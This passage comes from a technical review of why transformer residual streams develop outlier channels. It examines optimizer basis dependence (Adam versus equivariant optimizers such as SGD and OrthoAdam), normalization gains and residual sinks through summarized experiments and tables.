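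For gradient descent, $H$ is the learning rate times the identity. Muon, a recent optimizer that sets all nonzero singular values of the update to 1, corresponds to $H = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}$ without momentum. Adam's first step replaces each entry of $G$ with roughly its sign, and Singh proves that no fixed nonlinear function applied entry by entry can be equivariant.

Most optimizers in use keep running averages across steps, so the theorem does not cover them directly, and Singh checks them separately. Gradient descent with or without momentum, Muon and Shampoo are equivariant. So is scalar-Adam, a variant in which all weights share one average of squared gradients. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor are not equivariant.

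Other parts of training can also depend on the basis. *Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on visual anomaly detection, examines several of them for its own model. Weight decay does not depend on the basis, because rotation preserves the sum of squared weights. Initialization does when each weight is drawn uniformly from an interval, because the possible starting points fill a cube whose faces line up with the axes. The paper therefore does not attribute its remaining differences to Adam alone.

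Singh tested nine optimizers on reconstructing a known $40 \times 40$ matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements. Every equivariant run was more accurate than every coordinate-wise run, with relative errors of at most 0.313 compared with at least 0.337. The separation was less clean in larger problems. Shampoo with fixed damping did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, and signum, a version of signSGD with momentum, recovered the matrix almost exactly after a longer training schedule.

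Replacing Adam with gradient descent changes more than the treatment of coordinates, as a control in the same experiment shows. Adam had an error of 0.570 and scalar-Adam 0.201. Singh then gave each row of the weight matrix its own step size, shared across the columns, which restores equivariance but keeps some of Adam's uneven step sizes. This variant's error was 0.461, so breaking the rotation symmetry explained only about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam.

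Smaller steps do not remove Adam's dependence on the basis. Singh also fitted matrices to four hyperspectral images and lowered Adam's learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$. Adam's solutions got closer to those of gradient descent at first, but the gap levelled off at hundreds to thousands of times the distance between two gradient-descent runs.

### Twins inside an attention head

The clearest test of this dependence in a transformer uses attention heads. An attention head scores pairs of tokens by comparing a query vector $W_Q x_i$ with a key vector $W_K x_j$. The score depends on the weights only through $W_Q^\top W_K$, so multiplying both matrices by the same orthogonal matrix $A$ has no effect:

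$$(A W_Q)^\top (A W_K) = W_Q^\top A^\top A\, W_K = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Singh calls two networks that differ only by such rotations "gauge twins". They start out computing the same function, and Singh trains both on the same data in the same order. If the optimizer is equivariant, they should keep computing the same function.

Rounding errors can also make two runs diverge, so each optimizer needs a baseline. Singh uses a "noise twin", an unrotated run whose initial weights are given a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$. The networks had two layers and four heads and learned addition modulo 47. The table gives the relative distance between the outputs of each pair.

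| Optimizer and twin | Before training | After 1 step | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, gauge twin | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.77 |
| Adam, noise twin | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| SGD, gauge twin | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Scalar-Adam, gauge twin | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
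| Muon, gauge twin | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.85 |
| Muon, noise twin | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.87 |

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) estimates each gradient from a batch of data, which here was the whole training set. Adam's gauge twins separate at the first step, by about 12,000 times as much as its noise twins. Muon's gauge twins also end far apart, but so do its noise twins, which suggests numerical instability.

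By the end of training, $W_Q^\top W_K$ differed by 56% between Adam's gauge twins, but their validation accuracies were nearly identical. On a character-level language task, Adam's twins again separated at the first step and ended with losses of 1.579 and 1.585. Adam reached different solutions of similar quality because of a change of coordinates that leaves the loss function unchanged. The experiment does not show whether either solution aligned with the axes of its own query space.

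### Ruling out arithmetic and normalization

Elhage and colleagues studied the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter transformer by ruling out possible causes of its preferred basis. They called a value an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6, ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and counted the coordinates that held at least one outlier. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280, and the number grew with depth.

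They first suspected LayerNorm, so they removed its mean subtraction and per-channel gains, leaving one learned scale for the whole vector. The new model performed as well as the old one. Its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm was not necessary for the outliers in this model.

The other possible cause was floating-point arithmetic. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If a trained model relied on this, rotating its weights should hurt its predictions. As described earlier, random rotations changed the loss far less than changing the random seed did.

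That test covers only the forward pass of a finished model, and precision could still matter for gradients during training. So Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every layer reads the stream $x$ through the same rotation $R^\top$ and writes back through $R$. If we define $z = R^\top x$, an MLP layer computes (apart from normalization)

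$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, z), \qquad z \leftarrow z + W_{\text{out}}\, h ,$$

which is the ordinary transformer with $z$ in place of $x$. The weights, and Adam's statistics for them, are in the basis of $z$, while the computer stores and adds up the stream in the basis of $x$. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a basis.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But when Elhage and colleagues measured the shared-rotation model's activations in the basis of $z$, just before the MLP layers, the tails were about as heavy as in the original model, so the outliers had followed the basis of the weights. In the independent-rotations model, the same measurement gave only small tails, mostly in early layers.

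The shared-rotation result is strong evidence against a role for floating-point addition in the stream, but it doesn't isolate Adam as the cause. With exact arithmetic, that model is mathematically equivalent to the original, so any mechanism that acts on the stored weights would have produced the same outcome. The independent-rotations run also indicates that outliers form only when many layers work in the same basis. This makes sense if each layer pushes a few coordinates slightly, because the pushes can add up in the same channels when the layers share axes.

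Elhage and colleagues attributed the preferred basis to Adam only provisionally. Adam was the strongest basis-dependent operation left after they ruled out the others, but they did not train a model with another optimizer, and they left open the possibility of another, unidentified mechanism.

### Replacing Adam with gradient descent

Caples and Neuhaus compared Adam with SGD plus momentum by training a 12-million-parameter transformer with each on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of past gradients. Averaging is linear, so SGD with momentum is still equivariant.

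The excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose during training with Adam, ending above 100, but stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, though Adam needed only about one-sixteenth as many steps. Caples and Neuhaus considered this conclusive proof that Adam causes the outlier channels.

The matched loss rules out the objection that the SGD model had learned less. The difference in training length is harder to dismiss, although it would be odd if extra training prevented outliers, since they grow as Adam training continues. The larger problem is that the optimizers differ in more than their dependence on coordinates, as Singh's row-pooling control shows. Comparing them therefore cannot establish whether outliers come from adaptive step sizes in general or from Adam's use of the stored basis in particular.

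### Moving Adam's statistics to another basis

*From Attention to Activation*, by Kaul, Ma, Elezi and Deng, describes an optimizer that separates these possibilities. OrthoAdam keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes but computes them in a random basis. Before training, it draws a fixed orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each parameter array. At every step it then

1. rotates the gradient, $\bar g = Qg$;
2. updates the running averages of $\bar g$ and of its squared entries;
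3. computes Adam's usual step $\bar s$ from those averages;
4. rotates the step back, $s = Q^\top \bar s$, and applies it to the weights.

A derivation in *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) shows that Adam with a fixed rotation of this kind is equivalent to ordinary Adam on rotated parameters. OrthoAdam therefore depends on a basis as much as Adam does, but its basis differs from the one in which the model stores its weights. Because each array has its own $Q$, the layers also don't share an optimizer basis, as in Elhage and colleagues' independent-rotations model.

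Kaul and colleagues also changed the attention layers. Ordinary softmax forces the attention weights of each head to add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something, often the first token. Their softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i) = \frac{\exp(x_i)}{1 + \sum_j \exp(x_j)} .$$

The weights can now all be close to zero.

The ablation used GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters and no bias terms in their linear layers, trained on about 5 billion tokens of web text. Kurtosis is computed for each token after subtracting that token's mean, then averaged over layers, so the Gaussian value is still 3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. "Single scale" means that normalization learns one gain for the whole vector.

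| Optimizer | Normalization | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | LayerNorm | softmax | 26.9 | 263.7 | 1,104 |
| Adam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.5 | 244.7 | 649 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, per-channel gains | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 230.4 | 629 |
| Adam | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSProp | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax-1 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
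| SGD with momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax-1 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax-1 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax-1 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 26.6 | 188.4 | 515 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, per-channel gains | softmax-1 | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737 |
| OrthoAdam | RMSNorm, single scale | softmax | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726 |

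The most informative comparison is between Adam and OrthoAdam, both trained for the same length with single-scale normalization and softmax-1. Kurtosis falls from 140 with Adam to 3.0 with OrthoAdam, while perplexity barely changes. The optimizers differ only in OrthoAdam's rotation, so in this architecture Adam's use of the stored basis is enough to create outlier channels, while adaptive step sizes alone are not.

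RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the running average of the gradient, also produces outliers, though with only half the kurtosis that Adam does. So dividing by squared gradients is enough to produce them. Kaul and colleagues attribute the outliers to both of Adam's running averages, but averaging the gradient is a linear operation and cannot favour an axis by itself. The kurtosis of 5.0 under SGD with momentum confirms this. Momentum may still amplify a preference that the division creates.

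The SGD rows need some caution because those models trained eight times as long as the others. The one without momentum also ended with a much worse perplexity of 33.4, so its low kurtosis might partly reflect poor training. The SGD run with momentum is better evidence because it reached a lower perplexity than Adam and still had few outliers.

### How a small gradient could become a large channel

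Kaul and colleagues propose that the outliers come from how Adam scales its updates. Adam divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, so when a coordinate's gradients are unusually small, the weights that feed it take steps far too large for their gradients. This happens especially early in training, when the averages are still unreliable. Large weights then produce large activations.

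To check this, they examined the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ in each layer of a 130-million-parameter model. For every residual coordinate, they compared the size of the weights that write to it with the sum of the corresponding squared-gradient averages. Wherever the weights were outliers, the squared-gradient averages were unusually small. In a model trained with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, both quantities varied much less across coordinates.

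This pattern fits the proposed mechanism, but causation could also run the other way. RMSNorm's output doesn't change when its input vector is rescaled, so the gradient passing back through it has no component along that vector. If one coordinate makes up most of the vector, that coordinate's gradient must be close to zero. A channel that became large for any reason would therefore have small squared gradients. Tracking channel size and squared gradients from the first steps of training would help show which changes first. Caples and Neuhaus also listed the exact mechanics within Adam as an open question.

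### Why Adam is not the only cause

Outlier channels can appear even with OrthoAdam, so Adam's stored-basis statistics are not their only cause. In the last three rows of the ablation, changing a single component of the model that had a kurtosis of 3.0 raises kurtosis to 188 with LayerNorm, 381 with per-channel RMSNorm and 323 with ordinary softmax.

Per-channel gains are a plausible second cause of outliers, because they multiply the stored coordinates directly, whatever basis the optimizer uses. With these gains in RMSNorm, OrthoAdam gave a higher kurtosis than Adam (381 against 230). This result also conflicts with the idea that Adam and the gains each add their own share of outliers.

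The softmax row is more puzzling because softmax operates across tokens, never on individual residual coordinates, so it cannot single out an axis. It could explain why some tokens acquire very long vectors, but something else must align those vectors with the stored axes. Single-scale normalization and OrthoAdam remove the two obvious candidates, and the ablation does not identify the remaining cause.

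In longer training runs, Kaul and colleagues reported the first token separately, which offers a partial explanation. All the models in this table had single-scale normalization and 130 million parameters.

| Model | Optimizer | Attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style | Adam | softmax | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 style | Adam | softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
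| GPT-2 style | OrthoAdam | softmax | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 style | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2 style | Adam | softmax | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama-2 style | Adam | softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama-2 style | OrthoAdam | softmax | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama-2 style | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2-style models, OrthoAdam alone removes most of the kurtosis on later tokens, where outlier channels appear, but leaves most of it on the first token, where massive activations occur. Softmax-1 alone lowers the first token's kurtosis but not that of later tokens. This supports Kaul and colleagues' view that outlier channels and attention to the first token are separate phenomena.

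The Llama-2-style models do not fit that account. OrthoAdam alone had no visible effect on either group of tokens, but with softmax-1 it removed nearly all of the excess kurtosis. In that architecture, the basis Adam uses matters only once softmax-1 is added to attention. So the claim that Adam causes outlier channels is true in some settings but incomplete in others.

The ablation includes SGD only with single-scale normalization and softmax-1, the same conditions under which OrthoAdam works, so it cannot show whether SGD would avoid outliers with LayerNorm or ordinary softmax. The tables also don't report variation between random seeds, which makes differences such as 230 against 381 difficult to interpret.

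### Shorter vectors or rotated ones?

Kurtosis can fall to 3 while the vector's norm stays large, and something like this seems to have happened in one of the larger OrthoAdam models.

In the GPT-2-style model with 350 million parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered the kurtosis on later tokens from 161.8 to 3.1, and the largest activation fell from about 3,800 to 333. If 1,024 entries look Gaussian, the largest is typically a little over three times their root-mean-square size, so a maximum of 333 implies entries of around 100 and a vector of length about 3,000. This is a rough estimate from averages over layers, and it would be lower if the maximum covers many tokens. The model may have kept most of the vector's length and spread it over all the coordinates.

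In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, by contrast, the largest activation on later tokens dropped from 7,051 to 132. Spreading a vector of length 7,051 over a few thousand coordinates would leave maximum entries of several hundred, so the vector must also have become shorter. Changing the optimizer and the attention can evidently affect both the size of activations and their alignment with an axis, but kurtosis alone measures only the alignment.

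### Rotating the parameters or the data

Other experiments examine Adam's performance instead of its outliers. Maes and colleagues rotated gradients before passing them to Adam and rotated the resulting steps back, as OrthoAdam does, but varied how many weights each rotation mixed. Rotating all the parameters together slowed training by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small vision transformer. Rotations within single layers slowed training less. Rotation barely affected a ResNet, an older type of image model in which Adam has little advantage over SGD.

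Rotating only among the weights that lead into the same output neuron did not significantly hurt Adam's performance in any of the models. For $W_{\text{out}}$, an output neuron is a residual coordinate, so this rotation never mixes weights that write to different residual coordinates. Adam seems to benefit from treating different outputs separately and to gain little from adapting to each weight within one output. This is consistent with the idea that Adam gives residual channels a special role when layers write to them.

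Maes and colleagues also found that global rotations made Adam's squared-gradient averages more alike, so step sizes varied less between weights. Kaul and colleagues saw the same effect under OrthoAdam. But the stored basis is not the best one for Adam. When Maes and colleagues rotated each layer into the singular directions of its gradient, updating those directions every 200 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than without rotation.

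DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, studied the effect of rotating the data. For a network whose first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix, rotating the data has the same effect as rotating those weights. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two classes of points in the plane, where the ideal boundary is curved. On the original data, Adam learned a nonlinear boundary close to the ideal, while gradient descent learned a straight line. After a rotation of $\pi/32$, less than 6 degrees, Adam also learned a straight line, which was worse than the one gradient descent learned.

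Their proof covers SignGD, a simplified version of Adam without running averages, and their experiments show similar behaviour for Adam itself. In the rotated problem, SignGD's boundary is the line $x_1 = -x_2$, whatever the rotation angle. This is because SignGD moves every weight by the same amount, so whenever both gradient entries are nonzero, a two-dimensional weight vector moves along a diagonal. Here that diagonal is $(1, 1)$, and the boundary is perpendicular to it.

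In this example, the coordinate-wise rule favours directions that use both coordinates equally, the opposite of neuron alignment. This counts against the assumption that Adam always favours coordinate axes. A transformer's residual stream is a very different setting, and its outlier channels are real. But Adam's lack of equivariance is not enough to explain them, because it is equally compatible with alignment to the diagonals.

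### From large activations to learned features

The experiments that connect Adam to outliers used small models, from 12 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and Kaul and colleagues trained on sequences of only 256 tokens. They also found high kurtosis in the publicly released Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 55 and a value of 1,227 on the first token, so the phenomenon persists at larger scales. But retraining that model with SGD or OrthoAdam would be expensive, and its outliers might have a different mixture of causes.

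Outlier channels may not correspond to features, which is a more serious problem for interpretability. Kaul and colleagues found that the same channels were outliers whatever the input in the models they examined. They hypothesize that these channels are an artefact of the optimizer and represent no meaningful feature. If they are right, Adam's best-documented effect on the residual basis is to fill a few coordinates with nearly constant values, which would raise per-token kurtosis without making any neuron easier to interpret.

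However, Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence suggesting that features do align with the outlier channels. De Varda and colleagues also found that the stored basis had a small advantage when they matched coordinates across models, which is compatible with some weak alignment of features. They did not vary the optimizer, so the advantage cannot be attributed to Adam from their comparison.

All of the outlier measurements also come from the residual stream, whereas sparsity constraints usually act on hidden neurons. There, the activation function already privileges the neuron axes, and Adam keeps its statistics in the same basis. Residual-stream kurtosis therefore cannot show how much Adam contributes to alignment in hidden neurons. Measuring that would require training matched models with Adam and with an equivariant optimizer, then comparing how selective their neurons are.

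## Do normalization layers create outlier channels, and are the outliers useful?

Normalization layers contribute to outlier channels, but not only through their learned gains. Outliers also appear when a layer only divides each vector by its size, which treats all directions alike. One explanation is that a network uses a very large coordinate to control how much this division shrinks the other coordinates. Other researchers see the outliers as a side effect of Adam, since several models without them perform just as well.

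### The parts of a normalization layer

He and colleagues write the common normalization layers as one formula:

$$\text{Norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - c\,\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the average of the coordinates of $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is the root mean square of $x - c\,\mu(x)$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. LayerNorm has $c = 1$ and learns both the gains $\gamma$ and the biases $\beta$. RMSNorm has $c = 0$, so it doesn't subtract the mean, and it has no biases. Simple RMSNorm also fixes every gain at 1, so it only divides $x$ by $\sigma(x)$.

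The division does not depend on the basis. It preserves the ratios between a token's coordinates, so it cannot by itself turn an ordinary channel into an outlier.

Mean subtraction depends on the basis, but the direction it removes makes the same angle with every axis, so it favours none of them. If one of $d$ channels holds a value $L$ and the rest are zero, subtraction lowers every channel by $L/d$, which hardly affects the outlier.

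The gains act on individual axes. They all start at 1, and multiplying by 1 breaks no symmetry, but the way they learn does. Let $\hat x_\alpha$ be the vector for token $\alpha$ after division and $g_\alpha$ the gradient at the layer's output. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \gamma_i} = \sum_\alpha g_{\alpha i}\,\hat x_{\alpha i} .$$

These are the diagonal entries of the matrix $\sum_\alpha g_\alpha \hat x_\alpha^\top$. A rotation mixes the diagonal with the rest of the matrix, but only the diagonal entries update the gains. So even plain gradient descent makes the gains depend on the stored basis.

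The biases can favour an axis only if the optimizer does, because a rotated bias vector is just another bias vector.

### Gains and biases as the first suspects

He and colleagues cite early studies that traced outliers to gains and biases that had become extreme during training. *Training Transformers with 4-bit Integers* (2023) describes Outlier Suppression, a method from that period whose developers found that LayerNorm amplified outliers. By moving the gains elsewhere and clipping some values, they could run BERT, an early language model, at 6-bit precision.

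A normalization layer's gain can create an outlier in its output. *HiFA4* (2026) traces one to such a gain in Qwen3-8B, which also normalizes the key vectors inside attention. In the first layer, key channel 51 has a gain of about 34 and reaches a magnitude of about 155, so its magnitude before the gain was only about 4.6.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) also traces outlier channels to normalization, and reports that the gains add more of them. Division preserves the ratios between channels within a token, so the first finding probably reflects a change across tokens. Division brings long and short vectors to the same scale, which makes a consistently large channel easier to see.

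But these observations concern the normalized vector, not the residual stream. In Pre-Norm, now the usual arrangement, a layer normalizes a copy of the stream and passes it to attention or the MLP, so normalization leaves the stream unchanged. A large gain therefore does not directly enlarge a residual channel, but it can do so indirectly. The gradient flowing back into channel $i$ of the stream is multiplied by $\gamma_i$, so unequal gains change how strongly earlier layers learn to write to each channel.

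### Outliers without gains

He and colleagues tested whether the per-channel gains are necessary for outliers by training 130-million-parameter transformers with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and Simple RMSNorm. Channel-RMS kurtosis rose steeply during training in all of them and reached its highest value with Simple RMSNorm, which has no gains. Outliers also appeared whether normalization came before each layer or after the residual addition. Elhage and colleagues also found heavy tails after removing the gains.

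Outliers can therefore form without the gains, although the gains can also cause them. In *From Attention to Activation*, restoring the gains was enough to bring outliers back in a model that had none.

He and colleagues then removed normalization from the residual path altogether. A model that trains badly might have few outliers for uninteresting reasons, so they designed a replacement, the Outlier Protected (OP) block, to train as well as the standard one. It makes up for the missing normalization in three ways:

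- It multiplies whatever attention and the MLP add to the stream by a factor below 1, which gets smaller in deeper models.
- It limits the attention scores, usually by normalizing queries and keys, because without this some tokens attend to only one other token and training becomes unstable.
- Optionally, it rescales the inputs to the MLP's activation function.

On a dataset of books, OP and Pre-LN (Pre-Norm with LayerNorm) both reached a perplexity of 13.9 at 1.2 billion parameters and 16.2 at 320 million. At 100 million, OP was slightly better, with 18.9 against 19.1. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the worst Pre-LN layer and at around 20 with OP. The difference persisted in a 7-billion-parameter model, though He and colleagues trained it on only 6 billion tokens. Average kurtosis across layers exceeded 600 with Pre-Norm and stayed below 10 with OP, at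 the same loss.

These results show that a transformer can train well without extreme outliers, but they do not isolate the effect of normalization's division, because switching to the OP block also removes the gains and scales down each layer's contribution to the residual stream. Scaling down these contributions reduced outliers in Pre-LN models too, so it may account for some of OP's benefit.

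He and colleagues connect normalization to outliers through the similarity between tokens. By the Gram matrix identity, channel-RMS kurtosis has a ceiling that rises as tokens become more alike. In the Pre-LN layer with the most extreme outliers, the average correlation between tokens peaked above 0.8, which puts the ceiling at 64% of $d$ or higher. Kurtosis and correlation also peaked at similar training steps. A high ceiling means that the tokens share a large component, but it doesn't explain why that component lies on an axis.

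### How Adam's step sizes matter

Lowering Adam's maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the outliers without slowing convergence in He and colleagues' smaller models. Raising Adam's constant $\epsilon$ also reduced them.

Adam's constant $\epsilon$ matters most for weights with small gradients. Suppose the square root of a weight's squared-gradient average is $10^{-7}$. With the default $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the denominator is $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, so Adam almost fully compensates for the small gradient. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the denominator is about 92 times larger, which makes the step about 92 times smaller, and Adam behaves more like gradient descent for such weights. In the 7-billion-parameter Pre-Norm model, the larger $\epsilon$ brought peak kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning significantly.

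He and colleagues also replaced AdamW, a common version of Adam, with SOAP. SOAP works like OrthoAdam, except that it computes its rotations from past gradients instead of drawing them at random. The table compares AdamW and SOAP in 125-million-parameter models trained on about 12 billion tokens, all with the same learning rate and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

| Block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
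|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| Pre-Norm with gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 | 14.99 | 14.65 |
| OP | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

AdamW with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ gave the Pre-LN model a kurtosis of 43.6. That run differs from the SOAP run, which gave 5.1, in both optimizer and $\epsilon$, so 61.4 is the better baseline for SOAP.

He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from Pre-Norm layers interacting with optimizers that adapt a separate learning rate for each weight. The first and last rows support this in one sense: replacing either the block or the optimizer removes most of the kurtosis, so the extreme value requires both the original block and the original optimizer. But the effects of the two changes look almost independent in proportional terms, because switching to SOAP cuts kurtosis by a factor of 12 in the Pre-LN model and 10 in the OP model.

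The gated-attention row fits less well. Gated attention multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor, which can turn a head off. It halves the kurtosis under AdamW, but under SOAP its kurtosis is more than three times that of ordinary Pre-LN. The table doesn't report how much kurtosis varies between training runs, so this result may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that SOAP fully prevents outliers.

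Expanding the training updates in powers of the learning rate $\eta$ suggests why large steps matter so much. If a step changes an activation from $x$ to $x + \eta u$, the activation's square changes by $2\eta x u + \eta^2 u^2$. The first term can have either sign, but the second is never negative and grows with the square of the learning rate. He et al. found that terms beyond the first order in $\eta$ were the main cause of rising kurtosis, which fits the effects of both the learning rate and $\epsilon$.

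### One large channel can rescale the others

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers have a function. In their account, a large coordinate increases the denominator of RMSNorm, which shrinks all the other coordinates. They call outlier channels "residual sinks" by analogy with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention while carrying little information.

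Let $r$ be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector. If the outlier's gain is at most a fraction $\rho$ of the largest gain $\gamma_{\max}$, Qiu and colleagues show that the normalized vector's root-mean-square size is at most

$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1 - r^2) + \rho^2 r^2} .$$

When $\rho$ is tiny, this bound is close to $\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, which falls as the outlier grows.

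In set A, the earlier example of an outlier channel, the constant 32 makes up half of the squared length, so division shrinks the ordinary channels from 1 to 0.71. If the constant grows to 320, they shrink to 0.10. The outlier is then about 32 after division, but a gain of 0.006 reduces it to 0.19. The next matrix therefore receives smaller values from the ordinary channels and very little of the outlier.

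Trained models have gains of this kind. Qiu and colleagues found the outlier in channel 304 of a model with 24.6 billion parameters. The gain there fell as low as 0.004, while most other gains stayed near 1. In the early account, by contrast, gains amplified outliers.

A constant outlier shrinks the other channels after RMSNorm, as a smaller gain would, but it can also preserve differences in length between token vectors. Without an outlier, RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, so vectors of length 64 and 32 come out equally long. If an added channel holds a constant 320, the ordinary channels have about 0.20 and 0.10 times the length of the whole vector, and nearly all of the twofold difference survives. This is only one possible use, and Qiu and colleagues leave open why training needs such rescaling.

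### Suppressing outliers and replacing their function

If outliers are useful for rescaling, suppressing them should hurt performance, and giving the network another way to rescale should make them unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues tested both predictions with 2-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens.

For the first test, they clipped large values in the residual stream or replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which computes $\gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$. DyT acts on each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate cannot rescale the others.

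For the second, they added one of two components. PreAffine multiplies each channel of the vector by a learned factor before RMSNorm, so an activation that is moderate in the residual stream can become large inside the layer. GatedNorm multiplies each channel of the normalized vector $y$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from $y$.

| Model | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
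| Standard attention and RMSNorm | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, clipped at 100 | diverged | – |
| Standard attention, DyT | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention and RMSNorm | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, DyT | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, DyT with a gate | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
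| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

DyT had by far the lowest peak activation of the standard-attention models but a much higher loss. (Qiu and colleagues print the gap as 0.259, although the listed losses differ by 0.252.) The comparison is seriously confounded because DyT diverged at the baseline's learning rate and converged only at one about 9 times lower. Lower learning rates reduce outliers on their own, as He and colleagues found, so the drop from 6,000 to 73 overstates the effect of removing normalization.

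The result also partly conflicts with the OP experiments, where removing normalization from the residual path did not hurt performance. OP compensates by scaling down each layer's contribution and controlling attention, whereas DyT only replaces one operation with another. So a transformer can evidently work without rescaling by outliers if its design compensates for the loss.

Clipping is more direct because it leaves normalization in place. Clipping at thresholds of 100 and 10 made standard models diverge, but this does not show that outlier channels are essential, because clipping also removes massive activations. In the model with gated attention, which already reduces massive activations, clipping everything above 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. For comparison, *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 between three seeds for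 a 1-billion-parameter model in a much shorter experiment. On this evidence, outlier channels may help once massive activations are under control, but the measured benefit is small.

The replacement experiments are stronger evidence for Qiu and colleagues' account. PreAffine cut the peak from 2,800 to 640, and GatedNorm cut it to 430, both with slightly lower loss. In a larger PreAffine model, one channel had a factor of 7.19 before normalization and a gain of 0.06 after it, so the large value and its suppression had both moved into the parameters. With GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, as expected if no channel needed suppressing.

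GatedNorm also adds a nonlinear operation to the network, which could improve the loss for unrelated reasons. A simpler gate, which multiplies each token's whole normalized vector by a single number that it computes, helps separate the two effects. This gate reduced the outlier channels about as much as GatedNorm did but left the loss close to the baseline. Because it can only change the vector's overall size, the result supports the claim that outliers serve to rescale.

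All of these models used Adam and had per-channel parameters, so the experiments are evidence about what the large values are for, but not about why they occupy single channels.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Qiu and colleagues apply the same account to attention, where softmax does the normalizing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other common models, the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Such a token, called an attention sink, has a small value vector, so attending to it shrinks the attention output. Massive activations help produce these sinks, because normalization then makes the first token's vector nearly one-hot, which attention can detect.

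Massive activations, attention sinks and outlier channels often occur together, but not always. Qwen3-235B has all three, with two channels above 1,000 on the first token. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which weakens its attention sinks and leaves no prominent massive activations, but one channel remains larger than the rest across tokens. GPT-OSS has a learned substitute for the sink token. It has neither massive activations nor attention sinks on real tokens, but it still has outlier channels. Reducing attention sinks therefore doesn't necessarily remove outlier channels.

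Experiments that delete massive activations from trained models are difficult to interpret because the results depend on the model and on where the activations are deleted. Raman and colleagues set them to zero in the MLP of Llama-2-13B, just before the layer's last matrix, and perplexity hardly changed (4.36 to 4.37). Setting them to zero just after that matrix raised perplexity above a million. In GPT-2, neither deletion mattered much. Even a collapse shows only that the finished model relies on its massive activations, not that a model trained without them would be worse.

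### Changing the optimizer and the gains together

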